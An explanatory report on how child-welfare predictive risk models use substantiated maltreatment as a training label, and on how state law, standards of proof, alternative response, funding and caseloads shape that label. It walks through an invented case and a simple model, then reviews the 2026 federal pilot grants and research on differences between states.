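# Substantiated maltreatment as a training label: how state law, policy and caseloads shape child-welfare prediction

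## How child protection decisions become training data

Child protective services are the public agencies in the United States that take reports of child abuse and neglect (together called maltreatment), investigate them, and arrange help for families or, in some cases, foster care. A handful of these agencies use predictive risk models, which combine a family's administrative records into a score for the chance of some later event. To build one, analysts need thousands of past cases in which they know whether the event happened. Databases record official decisions about maltreatment rather than maltreatment itself. Substantiation, an agency's finding after an investigation that maltreatment occurred under state law, seems a natural stand-in. How good a stand-in it is depends on how agencies reach that finding, which differs among them.

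The finding comes late in a long selection process. In the 2024 federal fiscal year, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals, the federal term for calls or messages alleging maltreatment, and accepted 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post analysing the government's annual figures. From the accepted referrals, agencies identified 532,228 "victims", the official word for children with at least one substantiated or "indicated" allegation. The referral total is uncertain because several states do not report the referrals they turn away. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) puts the total at 3.8 million.

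### From a teacher's call to a finding

Maya, an invented example, is six and lives with her mother and younger brother. In March 2023 her teacher notices that she has come to school hungry several days in a row, and Maya mentions that nobody was home the night before. State law requires the teacher to report suspected neglect, so she calls the hotline. Education personnel are among the most frequent reporters, and made 21.1% of reports in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*.

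A hotline worker now decides whether to screen the report in. The Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a federal factsheet, gives two common reasons for screening a report out: there is too little information to follow up, or the situation falls outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. The worker may then direct the caller to other services, but nobody investigates the report or makes a finding. More than half of referrals nationally stop at this stage, but Maya's goes forward.

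Some jurisdictions would next consider an alternative response, in which a caseworker assesses what a low-risk family needs and offers services, usually without deciding whether maltreatment occurred. Maya's report goes to an investigation instead. Within a few days a caseworker talks to her, her mother, her teacher and perhaps her doctor, and at the end chooses a finding. "Substantiated" typically means that the worker believes an incident of abuse or neglect, as state law defines it, occurred. "Unsubstantiated" can mean either that the evidence was insufficient or that what happened did not meet the legal definition, according to the Children's Bureau, so it does not establish that the child was fine.

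Maya's caseworker substantiates neglect, which is a fairly unusual outcome. According to Child Welfare Monitor, of the children whom agencies investigated or assessed in 2024, 15.8% were classified as victims, 56.2% had unsubstantiated allegations and 13.9% received an alternative response. Another 11.8% had no allegation of their own, including children whom an agency looked at because of a report about someone else in the family.

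What happens to the family afterwards is a separate decision. Wisconsin DCF, the state's child welfare department, tells families that the finding rests on a preponderance of the evidence, has no connection to safety decisions, and does not settle whether the agency will offer services. Consistent with this, about 56% of victims nationally in 2024 (296,738 of 532,228) received services of some kind, according to Child Welfare Monitor. Families can also get help without a finding. The Children's Bureau notes that a worker who finds no abuse or neglect may still refer a family to services if the family needs them and is willing to take part. Maya's mother accepts help with child care. If she had refused and the agency had judged the risk high enough, it could have gone to juvenile court, where a judge would have heard evidence and decided independently whether maltreatment occurred.

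### The row in the database

The agency records every step in its case-management system. States also send records to a national collection. According to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment*, a child's record there covers the type of maltreatment, the agency's disposition, risk factors of the child and caregivers, services and the perpetrator. For a predictive model, an analyst flattens this history into one row per child per report. Maya's row might look like this.

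| Column | Entry | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Date of report | March 6, 2023 | Fixes what the agency knew |
| Age | 6 | Predictor |
| Source of report | School | Predictor |
| Allegation | Neglect | Predictor |
| Earlier reports naming her | 2 | Predictor |
| Sibling ever in foster care | 1 (yes) | Predictor |
| Substantiated within two years | 1 (yes) | Outcome label |

The predictors describe only what the agency could have known on the day of the call, since that is all a hotline worker will have when using the model. The last column is the outcome label, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. The analyst fills it in by checking what was recorded between the date of the report and, in this example, March 2025. In this invented model, any finding in that window counts, including the one from the investigation that the teacher's call set off. Two years is a realistic window. Oregon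 DHS's *Safety at Screening Report* also followed reports for two years and found that 13% of those assigned for investigation and 8% of those not assigned were followed by removal from home.

A 1 in that column means that someone investigated and recorded a finding. A 0 can mean that nothing bad happened to the child, but it can also mean that something did and nobody called, that a hotline worker screened the call out, that the family went to alternative response, or that the caseworker suspected neglect and could not prove it. If the agency had sent Maya's family to alternative response, the same missed meals and empty house would have gone into the data as a 0.

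Statisticians call a recorded event of this sort a proxy, because it takes the place of something they cannot observe.

### Fitting a model and reading its score

Suppose the analyst has 50,000 such rows. One of the simplest models is logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. With invented weights, and only two predictors for brevity:

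z = −2.9 + 0.4 × (earlier reports) + 0.7 × (sibling in foster care)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For Maya, z = −2.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = −1.4, and the score is about 0.20, or 20%. A fitting program searches for the weights that make the 1s and 0s in the label column as probable as possible, and the analyst then checks the model on rows kept out of the fitting. More complex machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but they are fitted to the same label column.

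A score of 20% means that among past children whose records looked like Maya's, about one in five had a finding within two years. It doesn't measure how serious the maltreatment would be, and it isn't evidence about what happened in her house last week. Agencies often show staff a simplified version, such as the 1-to-20 scale used by the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Analysts commonly judge a model by its calibration and its AUC. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. If 1,000 children score 20% and about 200 of them turn out to have the label, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 80 do, it overstates the risk. AUC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen child with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen child without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two children with the label score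 30% and 12%, and three without it score 20%, 10% and 5%, the child with the label scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 12% against 20%), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration, so a model needs both checks.

Both checks compare the score with the label. A model can pass them handsomely and still be wrong about children.

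### A recorded decision in place of harm

Go back to the 1,000 children who score 20%, and suppose, as no agency could ever know, that 300 of them suffered maltreatment during the two years. The agency heard about, investigated and substantiated 180 of those cases. It also substantiated 20 cases among the other 700 children by mistake. That makes 200 findings, so the model's 20% is perfectly calibrated, while the true rate of harm is 30%. In general:

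chance of a finding = (chance of maltreatment × share of maltreated children with a finding) + (chance of no maltreatment × share of other children with a finding)

The model estimates the probability that maltreatment will be substantiated, but its users want the probability that a child was harmed. If the state required stronger evidence, the same 1,000 children might yield 110 correct findings and 10 mistaken ones. A model refitted to the new records would then score them at 12%, even though the number of children harmed had not changed.

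If the two shares in the formula were the same for every child, scores would be too low or too high overall, but children at greater risk would still rank above children at lesser risk, as long as the agency substantiated real cases more often than mistaken ones. Label bias, where the shares differ systematically between places or groups, is a more serious problem. The model can then rank one child above another because of where the family lives or who investigated it, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

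People who work with predictive tools in child welfare describe their output differently. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Lance McCleve of Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare said the state's planned model would flag a case with "a really high likelihood of maltreatment in the near future". Jason Baron, a Duke University economist who ran a randomized trial of a different tool in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, described a high score as a high likelihood "of being removed two years later". Maltreatment is the outcome everyone cares about, but a model can't take it directly from agency files, which record events such as removals.

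Official statistics make the same substitution, but not always consistently. ACF's *Outcomes 1 and 2*, a federal data page, measures repeat maltreatment by counting a child as a victim after a substantiated, indicated or "alternative response" report. Child Welfare Monitor notes that the annual victim count leaves out alternative response.

Errors in the predictors are easier to fix than errors in the label, though the two are easily confused. Say that one of Maya's two earlier reports came from another county and never reached the database. Her z falls to −1.8 and her score to 14%. Better record-linking would fix that error and improve performance on test cases. Erin Dalton, who directs human services in Allegheny County, told StateScoop that states hesitate to adopt models because they fear their data is poor. But an agency could correct every predictor and still train on a flawed label.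 Testing would not expose the flaw, because the test cases have it too.

A sound score can also do damage if it is misused, as when a supervisor treats Maya's 20% as evidence that her mother has already neglected her. The opposite mistake is to ignore the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores, noticed extreme ones and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Where staff behave this way, both the harm from a bad label and the benefit of a good one are limited.

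### The federal programme of 2026

Until recently, these models concerned only a few counties and states. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which helps fund and oversee state child welfare programmes, now wants many more to adopt them. It held a roundtable in December 2025 and published an issue brief on March 5, 2026. The brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (ACF, 2026), presents automated models as more accurate, more consistent and much less work than the manual questionnaires most agencies use, and cites randomized trials and other studies as signs that the models could improve child safety. On May 28, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots, in a release that misdates both the roundtable and the brief by a year.

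ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the notice inviting applications, offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects, open only to state, territorial and tribal agencies. Under its monitoring requirements, applicants had to explain how they would recalibrate a model "by re-examining the relative weights of the variables", how they would set and evaluate risk thresholds, whether a threshold suited the jurisdiction, and when staff could override it.

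In the notice, ACF never asks applicants to choose, justify or test the event that their model will predict. It often uses the word "outcomes", but to mean the results of the project. It lists "forecasting maltreatment" as a possible use without saying what would count as maltreatment in the data.

This gap matters because none of the safeguards ACF does require checks the label itself. Re-examining the weights means refitting them to the same label. In the example above, an agency that recalibrated after the state tightened its standard of proof would lower its prediction for Maya's group from 20% to 12%, and the new prediction would be well calibrated. But if the agency's threshold for extra attention were 15%, those children would drop below it even though the danger they faced had not changed.

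Applicants could find better advice on choosing which outcome to predict in the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* (2026) from FREOPP, a think tank that favours the technology. Designers typically pick outcomes that happen often enough to measure reliably and that they regard as markers of future harm or of involvement with the system, such as repeat reports or entry to foster care. FREOPP recommends that states try a range of outcomes and then check the model against indicators it was not trained on, such as serious injuries and deaths.

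ACF received 21 applications and in August chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, as reported in StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Projects were due to start on September 30. Some concern foster placements or paperwork rather than predicting maltreatment. Others might predict it. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a system, built in-house, to identify children at higher risk of abuse or neglect. The Indiana Department of Child Services promises models "tailored to local data and needs" in *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). Neither announcement specifies the outcome the state will train on.

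Local data will differ widely between grantees. New Jersey recorded 1.2 victims per 1,000 children in 2024, the lowest rate in the country, compared with 7.2 nationally. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026) reports 4,640 substantiated victims among nearly 98,000 Missouri children who got a response, or about one in 21, compared with about one in six nationally. Most Missouri families went through an assessment that ends without any finding. If the state trained a model on substantiation, a large share of the 0s in its label column would belong to children for whom nobody had decided whether maltreatment occurred.

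## What state law and policy count as substantiated maltreatment

State victim rates differ partly because each state sets its own rules for who counts as a victim. Its legislature defines abuse and neglect, and state law and agency policy determine how strong the evidence must be and which reports can end in a finding. Congress sets only minimum standards in the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), and states must meet them to receive some federal funding.

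According to the Children's Bureau, the CAPTA minimum covers any recent act or failure to act by a parent or caretaker that results in death, serious physical or emotional harm, or sexual abuse or exploitation, or that "presents an imminent risk of serious harm". A later law added child sex trafficking. States must cover all of this but can go well beyond it.

### How a state turns conduct into a finding

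States differ on who can be found to have committed maltreatment. Oregon's agency can make a finding against someone who was not responsible for the child's care, such as a neighbour. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2024), a Washington think tank, no other state's law allows this. Alabama's agency cannot name anyone under 14 as a perpetrator. It handles reports of maltreatment by someone that young through an alternative response, so the family may get services but the agency makes no finding.

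Caseworkers also need a definition they can apply to a case. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Investigation Determination Guide* divides maltreatment under state law into five categories and 38 types, and lists the elements of each. An investigator can make a "true finding" only if the evidence makes every element more likely than not. One unmet element rules out a true finding, even if the evidence on the others is strong and the case as a whole is worrying.

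The possible findings also differ between states. Under the federal definition that Child Welfare Monitor quotes, "indicated" means that the agency could not substantiate maltreatment under state law but had reason to suspect it or to think a child was at risk. But in New York, "indicated" means what "substantiated" means elsewhere. An analyst who merged several states' records by matching these terms would group New York's substantiated cases with cases that were only suspected in other states.

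### One night alone under three states' laws

Suppose that the mother of Maya, the six-year-old in the earlier example, had a night shift and could not find a sitter on the night Maya mentioned to her teacher. Her mother put both children to bed, locked the door, went to work and came home at six in the morning. Neither child was harmed. The CAPTA minimum would require a finding only if the children had faced an imminent risk of serious harm, and reasonable people could disagree about whether they had.

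This would probably not count as neglect in Texas. According to Child Welfare Monitor, the state's legislature has narrowed the definition to require "blatant disregard" for the consequences of what a parent does or fails to do, as well as actual harm or immediate danger. A caseworker could argue that two small children alone overnight were in immediate danger, but blatant disregard would be harder to show because the mother had looked for a sitter and locked the door.

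New York's Family Court Act has a lower threshold. It covers a child who has suffered impairment, or is in imminent danger of it, because a parent failed to exercise a minimum degree of care, including in supervising the child. The caseworker does not have to show that the parent disregarded the consequences. Leaving a six-year-old in charge of a younger brother all night plausibly qualifies, so if Maya says nobody was home and her mother says an aunt was there, the finding depends on how much evidence the state requires.

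In Pennsylvania, staff would first have to decide which legal track the report belongs on. The state's Child Protective Services Law treats a failure to supervise as serious neglect when it is repeated, prolonged or egregious and puts the child at risk. One night might or might not meet that standard. If staff decided it did not, the report would go to a separate track for less serious concerns, and Maya would not appear in the federal victim count even if the county confirmed everything she had told her teacher.

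### Poverty and the narrowing of neglect

Maya's mother left the children alone because she could not arrange child care, and many families cannot do so because they lack money. Many states exempt neglect that results from poverty, but an exemption may cover only some kinds of neglect. New York's act excuses a parent who fails to supply food, clothing or shelter if the parent could not afford them and nobody offered the means, but it has no matching clause for supervision. Texas likewise excludes a failure to provide food, clothing or shelter that results mainly from financial inability, unless the parent has refused help. An exemption could therefore cover the hungry mornings in the teacher's report but not leaving the children alone, even if lack of money caused both.

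The Texas change is part of a broader movement. Many legislators and agency leaders now believe that neglect findings often reflect poverty and that intervention does more harm than good, according to Child Welfare Monitor, whose author disagrees with them. Agencies have tightened the rules for findings and rewritten their training for mandated reporters to discourage calls about poverty alone. Some states are also setting up "warmlines" to take such calls instead of the hotline. These policies may well be right for families, but they also reduce the number of findings, whether or not fewer children go hungry or unsupervised.

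### How much proof a finding needs

The weakest standard in common use has been "some credible evidence", which a caseworker can meet with believable evidence of maltreatment even if the evidence against it is stronger. A preponderance of the evidence means maltreatment is more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence must make maltreatment "highly probable or reasonably certain", according to the legal dictionary definition used in *The standard of proof at adjudication of abuse or neglect* (Provencher, Gupta-Kagan and Hansen, 2014). Kansas was the only state that required clear and convincing evidence to substantiate maltreatment when The Wichita Eagle (2014) examined its system.

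States have reasons for raising the standard that have little to do with counting harmed children. In Kansas, a finding put the perpetrator on a registry and barred that person from living, working or regularly volunteering in a regulated child-care facility. New York tells certain employers and licensing agencies, when they ask, whether someone is the subject of an indicated report. A higher standard reduces the risk that a parent loses a job over a mistaken finding, but it raises the risk that a mistaken decision not to make a finding leaves a child in danger.

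New York raised its standard of evidence for investigations begun on or after January 1, 2022. The New York State Assembly's *NY A02462* (2023), a bill that would have let people reopen older findings, quotes the law. A report from an earlier investigation is indicated if there is some credible evidence of maltreatment, while later investigations must find "a fair preponderance". The legislature passed the change in 2020, after the New York State Senate's *S. 6427--A* had proposed the same substitution in 2019. The text of the 2019 bill shows that the old law used both standards at different stages. Caseworkers could indicate a report on some credible evidence, but the state office reviewing a challenge had to consider whether there was a fair preponderance.

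New York cites the new standard to explain its falling victim count, according to Child Welfare Monitor. This is plausible, but annual counts cannot confirm it. Federal fiscal year 2022 began in October 2021, so it includes investigations under both standards, and the years around the change overlap with the pandemic and its aftermath. A better test, which the annual victim totals don't allow, would compare the share of investigations that ended in an indicated finding among those begun shortly before and shortly after January 1, 2022.

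Other states have made similar changes. An act summarised by the Vermont Legislature raises that state's standard of proof to a preponderance of the evidence and tightens its procedures for notice and appeal.

The best evidence on how much the standard of proof affects substantiation comes from Kahn, Gupta-Kagan and Hansen's *The Standard of Proof in the Substantiation of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2017). They analysed nearly 8 million reports from fiscal years 2000 to 2012 and found that a higher standard was associated with lower substantiation rates, and that raising the standard cut the probability of substantiation by up to 14 percent. They also found that children may be less likely to enter foster care after such a change. If so, the standard affects what happens to families as well as what the agency records.

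A 2022 study by Day, Tach and Mihalec-Adkins, as summarised by Luo, Epstein and colleagues (2026) in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies*, attributed a 12 to 13 percent drop in substantiated reports to higher standards of proof. This is close to the first estimate, which makes an effect of roughly that size credible, though not certain. A state that raises its standard may also be trying to reduce intervention in other ways, and some of the drop attributed to the standard may come from those efforts.

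Two older studies that Provencher and colleagues describe, by Flango in 1991 and Levine in 1998, were less conclusive. Both compared states at a single point in time. States with higher standards of proof substantiated less, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. Flango also found that the standard's effect varied little by type of maltreatment, although one might expect a high standard to matter most for emotional abuse, which is hard to prove.

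Provencher and colleagues studied the standard of proof that judges apply if the agency later takes a family to court. Eighteen states then required clear and convincing evidence at that stage, and the rest required a preponderance. The researchers thought caseworkers might substantiate less often if they expected a judge to require stronger evidence. They used a national survey of children whose investigations began in 1999 and 2000, but for substantiation they could compare only six states, of which two, Ohio and Pennsylvania, had the higher court standard. The odds of substantiation were about a fifth lower in those two states, but the estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with no effect. With only two states on one side, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the court standard from that of anything else distinctive about Ohio and Pennsylvania, although the paper's abstract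 presents the lower odds as a finding.

### Reports that cannot end in a finding

A higher standard of proof makes a finding of maltreatment less likely. Families assigned to an alternative response normally receive no finding unless new concerns return them to the investigation track.

States differ in which reports they treat this way and in whether they send the records to the federal database. Alabama uses "prevention assessments" for reports that suggest a risk of abuse or neglect but don't allege it, and left them out of its 2023 file of individual children, according to the Children's Bureau. Connecticut does not submit any of the calls it assigns to alternative response, Child Welfare Monitor notes. Analysts using the federal data can see that an agency responded to such a call and made no finding only if the state submits the record.

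The 2022 study by Day and her co-authors attributed an 11 percent drop in substantiated reports to differential response, another name for a system with an alternative track. States that adopted both differential response and a higher standard of proof had 24 percent fewer substantiated reports. A separate study of the years 2004 to 2017, also summarised by Luo and colleagues, found about 19 percent fewer substantiated reports and 17 percent less use of foster care in states with such programmes. One would expect fewer findings from the counting rule alone, but the drop in foster care could mean that early help made some children safer, or that agencies which prefer assessments also remove fewer children.

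Organizations that compile statistics can also change the count. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, which publishes data on children's wellbeing, counted children with an alternative response as victims before 2015 and has excluded them since. In any state that used alternative response heavily, the number of victims would appear to drop in 2015 even if nothing had changed at the state's agency.

Pennsylvania law divides reports into child protective services, for abuse and severe neglect, and general protective services, for less serious concerns. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes how the county, which includes Pittsburgh, handled each type. Staff had to start investigating a child protective report within 24 hours and could not screen it out. They could screen out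 a general protective report, visit the family before deciding, or open an investigation. They screened out 52% of the 116,436 general reports for which they recorded a decision between April 2010 and May 2016.

Only 17% of Allegheny's reports in 2015 were on the child protective track. The statewide share was similar in 2024, when Pennsylvania received 41,070 child protective reports and 176,496 general ones, according to Child Welfare Monitor. The general reports do not appear in the federal data, so Pennsylvania's victim rate of 1.7 per 1,000 children in 2023 describes a small, severe part of its caseload. If the state counted general reports and agencies confirmed them as often as child protective ones, the rate would be about 9 per 1,000, above the national average, but equal confirmation is only an assumption.

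Allegheny's predictive hotline tool can affect only the general reports, because staff must investigate the others anyway. The federal victim file has no findings on the general reports.

### How much of the gap between states do these rules explain?

The newest federal figures, for the year ending in September 2024, vary more between states than differences in how parents treat children could plausibly explain. At the top of the table, the 2024 figures come from Gigafact's *Does Maine have the country's worst child abuse rate?* (2026) and the 2023 figures from USAFacts' *How many children experience abuse or neglect in the US?*

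| Victims per 1,000 children | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rates | Massachusetts 16.2, Maine 15.0, Iowa 14.8, Kentucky 14.2, Alaska 13.8 | Maine 15.4, Massachusetts 14.9, Mississippi 14.9, West Virginia 14.7, Kentucky 14.1 |
| National rate | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Lowest rates | Kansas 2.6, Virginia 2.3, Washington 1.9, Pennsylvania 1.7, New Jersey 1.5 | New Jersey 1.2 |

Maine's rate in 2024 was nearly 13 times New Jersey's. Standards of proof and alternative response could explain only a little of that gap. If Maine started with neither a high standard nor an alternative track, and adopting both cut its rate by the 24 percent that Day and her co-authors estimated, the rate would fall from 15.4 to 11.7, still almost ten times New Jersey's. These are average effects, and the drop could be much larger in a state that sends most families to assessments, as Missouri does, but the standard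 of proof still cannot be the main reason for gaps of this size.

Gigafact reports that Maine's leaders point to the state's broad definition of maltreatment to explain its victim rate. The definition could matter more than the standard of proof because it can include whole categories of conduct, but the rates alone can't show whether it does. A state's victim rate also depends on how many children it investigates. Hawaii investigated or assessed only 12.0 of every 1,000 children in 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor. Even if it had found all of them to be victims, its rate would have been lower than Maine's. Referrals vary even more, from 19.2 per 1,000 children in Hawaii to 169.1 in Vermont, where the hotline also takes calls about truancy and juvenile delinquency.

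Rates of substantiated maltreatment also change faster within a state than family life probably does. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Child Maltreatment Trends* reports that Georgia's rate fell from 11 to 4 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2021, while North Carolina's rose from 3 to 9. Some of this may reflect real changes in harm, but it is unlikely that maltreatment itself fell by nearly two-thirds in one southern state and tripled in another over the same six years.

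The national trend raises the same difficulty. In 2024 the rate of substantiated maltreatment fell 3% and sexual abuse fell 10%, according to Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026), who regard the long decline as encouraging. They note that people have not become less willing to report, since reports have risen over time while confirmed cases have fallen. But stricter rules for confirming a case could still explain the decline. Narrower definitions of neglect can't fully explain it, because they would not reduce findings of sexual abuse.

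From 2018 to 2024, the victim rate fell from 9.2 to 7.2 per 1,000, or about 22%, according to figures compiled by Child Welfare Monitor. The number of children who received any response fell from 47.8 to 40.6 per 1,000, about 15%, while the share of those children found to be victims fell from 16.8% to 15.8%, about 6%. Most of the decline happened before a caseworker weighed any evidence. Screening is the most likely reason, since agencies accepted 57.6% of referrals in 2017 and 47.1% in 2024.

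Child Welfare Monitor also doubts that stricter rules explain even the smaller drop, because the share of children with unsubstantiated allegations hardly changed. But the total used to calculate that share includes children who had no allegation of their own, and they grew from 10.4% to 11.8% of it. When they are excluded, the share of victims fell from 18.8% to 17.9% and the share with unsubstantiated allegations rose from 62.8% to 63.7%. Stricter rules would produce this shift, but so would weaker cases reaching investigators, so the figures neither confirm nor refute the Texas and New York explanation.

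### Comparing whole sets of state policies

Studying policies one at a time may miss how they interact. Luo and colleagues tried to describe all of them together, using a 2021 database of 411 policy items for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. They used language models to score each jurisdiction's answer from 0 to 1 according to how strongly it supported the item's title. They tried six models and judged DeBERTa the best overall. They used its scores to extract three broad dimensions (the breadth of the maltreatment definition, the strictness of reporting duties and the use of alternative response) and to sort the jurisdictions into four groups by policy similarity.

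Six jurisdictions with weak reporting duties and penalties had the highest average rate of substantiated or indicated maltreatment, 17.5 per 1,000 children, compared with 9.7 to 11.7 in the other groups. Their rate of repeat maltreatment was also more than twice as high. The group with the broadest definitions, strictest reporting duties and most alternative response had the lowest rates of both. Luo and colleagues suggest that states may benefit from combining these policies.

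That recommendation goes further than the evidence. Alternative response keeps children out of the victim count, so a group of jurisdictions that uses it heavily will tend to have a low rate whether or not its children are safer. The researchers also compared the groups using all the reports that agencies had screened in, with or without a finding. The same six jurisdictions still ranked highest, but only one of the differences between groups remained statistically significant. Deaths from maltreatment, which depend less on this counting rule, did not differ significantly between the groups, but they are rare enough that a real difference could have gone undetected.

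The measurements are also rough. For an item on whether reporting was decentralised, one model the team tested gave 0.90 to the answer that every county had its own hotline and 0.59 to the answer that no county had one. The second score should have been close to 0. DeBERTa did worse than that model on the team's two approximate checks of descriptive answers like these and better at ranking plain yes and no answers, but the team had no set of correct answers from which to calculate an error rate. The difference in maltreatment rates had a p-value of 0.07, which is significant at the team's threshold of 0.10 but not at the usual 0.05.

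Still, the group with the broadest definitions had the lowest victim rate, which suggests that broad definitions don't produce high victim counts by themselves. Either other policies outweigh the definition, or the breadth score doesn't capture the parts of the definition that affect the counts. The score rises when a state's law explicitly lists emotional harm, abandonment and sexual abuse, which is different from how much danger a caseworker has to prove. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which states' substantiation rates ranged from 5% to 45%, and no single policy in these studies comes close to explaining that range.

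### What one standard covers in California

Substantiation rates vary widely by type of allegation even within a single state, where the written law is roughly constant. Finno-Velasquez, Bosk and colleagues (2018), in *Substantiation of Child Maltreatment Risks Identified By Reporters during the Hotline Assessment*, linked about 1.57 million California records from 2010 to 2014 to the risks that callers had described. Agencies substantiated neglect in 62.9% of cases alleging drug or alcohol use during pregnancy, but in fewer than 20% of those alleging inadequate food, shelter or medical care. They substantiated physical abuse in 27.0% of cases alleging severe injury and 7.0% of those alleging cruel or excessive punishment.

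This may be partly because some allegations are easier to prove. A hospital can test a newborn for drugs, but an empty cupboard may be full by the time a caseworker arrives. Exemptions for poverty may also reduce findings about food and shelter. A higher rate doesn't mean that the alleged maltreatment is more harmful to children. The finding doesn't always match the caller's description either, since neglect was the most common finding whatever risk the caller had described.

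McNellan, Putnam-Hornstein and Rebbe (2025), in *When Is Maltreatment Confirmed?*, studied only positive findings. They started with all California reports from January 2000 to August 2023 and kept those about children aged five and under whose addresses could be matched to census data. Of about 2.35 million child-reports (one child in one report), 667,401 had a finding serious enough to put the perpetrator on the state's child abuse index under the policy of the time. They sorted these into 13 types with a clustering program, which groups similar records without predefined groups, using characteristics of the child, the report and the neighbourhood.

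Three types consisted mainly of infants, many of them reported by medical staff, and three centred on family violence. Five involved neglect and differed in the children's race or ethnicity and in who made the report. The last two had little neglect and relatively high rates of physical, sexual and emotional abuse. All 667,401 carry the same positive label, although a newborn reported by a hospital may have little else in common with a five-year-old living with violence.

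The study clustered only substantiated cases, so it cannot show why agencies substantiated them. Race appears in the types, but this does not prove that caseworkers applied different standards to different families, because race was one of the characteristics the program used to form the groups. The index policy also changed during the 23 years, and older children might be grouped differently. But the mix of types varied between areas as well as over time, in a state whose standard for a finding is that maltreatment was "more likely than not". A label of 1 can therefore represent a different mix of cases in two California counties, even if their offices apply the law in the same way.

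## How funding, caseloads and local practice change the decision

Two caseworkers can apply the same law to the same family and reach different findings. The law defines maltreatment and sets the standard of proof, but a caseworker with limited time has to gather the evidence, weigh it and consider what a finding would do for the child. Researchers often group the influences on caseworkers using a framework called the decision-making ecology. *Illuminating the complexity of decision making in child welfare* (Allan, Hollinshead and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts as the case, the decision maker, the organisation and external factors.

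In Maya's investigation, the case is the missed meals and the night alone. The decision maker is a caseworker with her own training, experience and views about when the state should step in. The organisation is her office, with its caseload, its manager and any budget for child care. External factors include state policy, the courts and the press. Studies built on the framework have examined the case most often, so there is less evidence on the other three. But *The Decision to Substantiate Allegations of Child Maltreatment* (Font, Maguire-Jack and Dillard, 2020) used a nationally representative American study of investigations and found that agency characteristics predicted substantiation even after accounting for the child and family.

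A related theory separates the caseworker's assessment of how worrying the facts are from the threshold at which she acts. *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems* (Vis, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2022) applies it to child welfare in Norway. A budget cut or a heavy workload can move the threshold while the facts stay the same. It can also change which facts the caseworker has, since she may not have time to call Maya's doctor.

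A finding is supposed to concern what has already happened, but *Substantiated Child Maltreatment* (Stoddart, Trocmé and Fluke, 2018) found that in Ontario investigations, caseworkers' views of future risk also strongly influenced whether they substantiated current maltreatment. Part of this link may reflect the decision's effect on the worker's view of risk. Workers described their cases to the researchers at the end of the investigation, and someone who had just decided that a child was neglected might rate the future risk higher as a result.

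### A finding as the ticket to help

In some places a family cannot get continuing help from the agency unless the report is substantiated. Stoddart and colleagues report that this restriction applies in Alberta, Quebec and many American states. *Rethinking Child Protective Services Substantiation*, a 2010 set of slides from the University of Illinois School of Social Work, counted 11 states where substantiation controlled access to services. It gave the share of families receiving services as about 60% after a substantiated report and 30% after an unsubstantiated one. Substantiated cases tend to be more serious, so some of that gap would exist without such a rule.

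A rule that funds services only in substantiated cases gives a caseworker a reason to substantiate when she is in doubt. Suppose Maya's caseworker thinks the evidence of neglect is evenly balanced and that evening child care would solve the problem. If the county pays for child care only in substantiated cases, she may decide that the evidence is just good enough. In a county where a family centre offers child care to anyone, she can record the allegation as unsubstantiated and phone the centre. Maya gets the same help either way, but her label in the training data is 1 (substantiated) in the first county and 0 (unsubstantiated) in the second.

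As this mechanism predicts, Font and Maguire-Jack (2015), in *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, found that caseworkers were less likely to substantiate where more services were available. They used the second round of a national survey of American families investigated by child protection agencies, and controlled for the families' risk factors and the characteristics of their counties. Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, quotes a fuller version of the study, which reports fewer substantiations where agencies could serve unsubstantiated families and worked closely with other institutions.

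The survey shows what caseworkers decided, but their motives have to be inferred. Font and Maguire-Jack suggest that workers can be more lenient when they have somewhere else to send a family. But agencies with plenty of services may also believe more strongly in keeping families out of the system, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule that out. Constraints on how workers make decisions were more strongly associated with substantiation than services were, though not in a consistent direction. Structured decision-making was associated with fewer substantiated findings, while heavier use of standardised assessment tools was associated with more.

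Vis and colleagues found more direct evidence of the link between a finding and help in the case files of 883 completed Norwegian investigations. Families received services after 33.1% of reports about a parent's substance abuse and 41.7% of reports about a parent's mental illness. Whether they received services depended heavily on whether the worker had substantiated that problem. In Norway, "substantiated" means that the agency has a serious concern about the child's health or development, so the term already includes a judgement of need. American agencies are meant to keep that judgement separate, but Keddell cites work by Gillingham showing that some children receive a finding for reasons outside even a broad definition of abuse, such as behavioural problems or having no caregiver.

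### Do busy caseworkers substantiate less?

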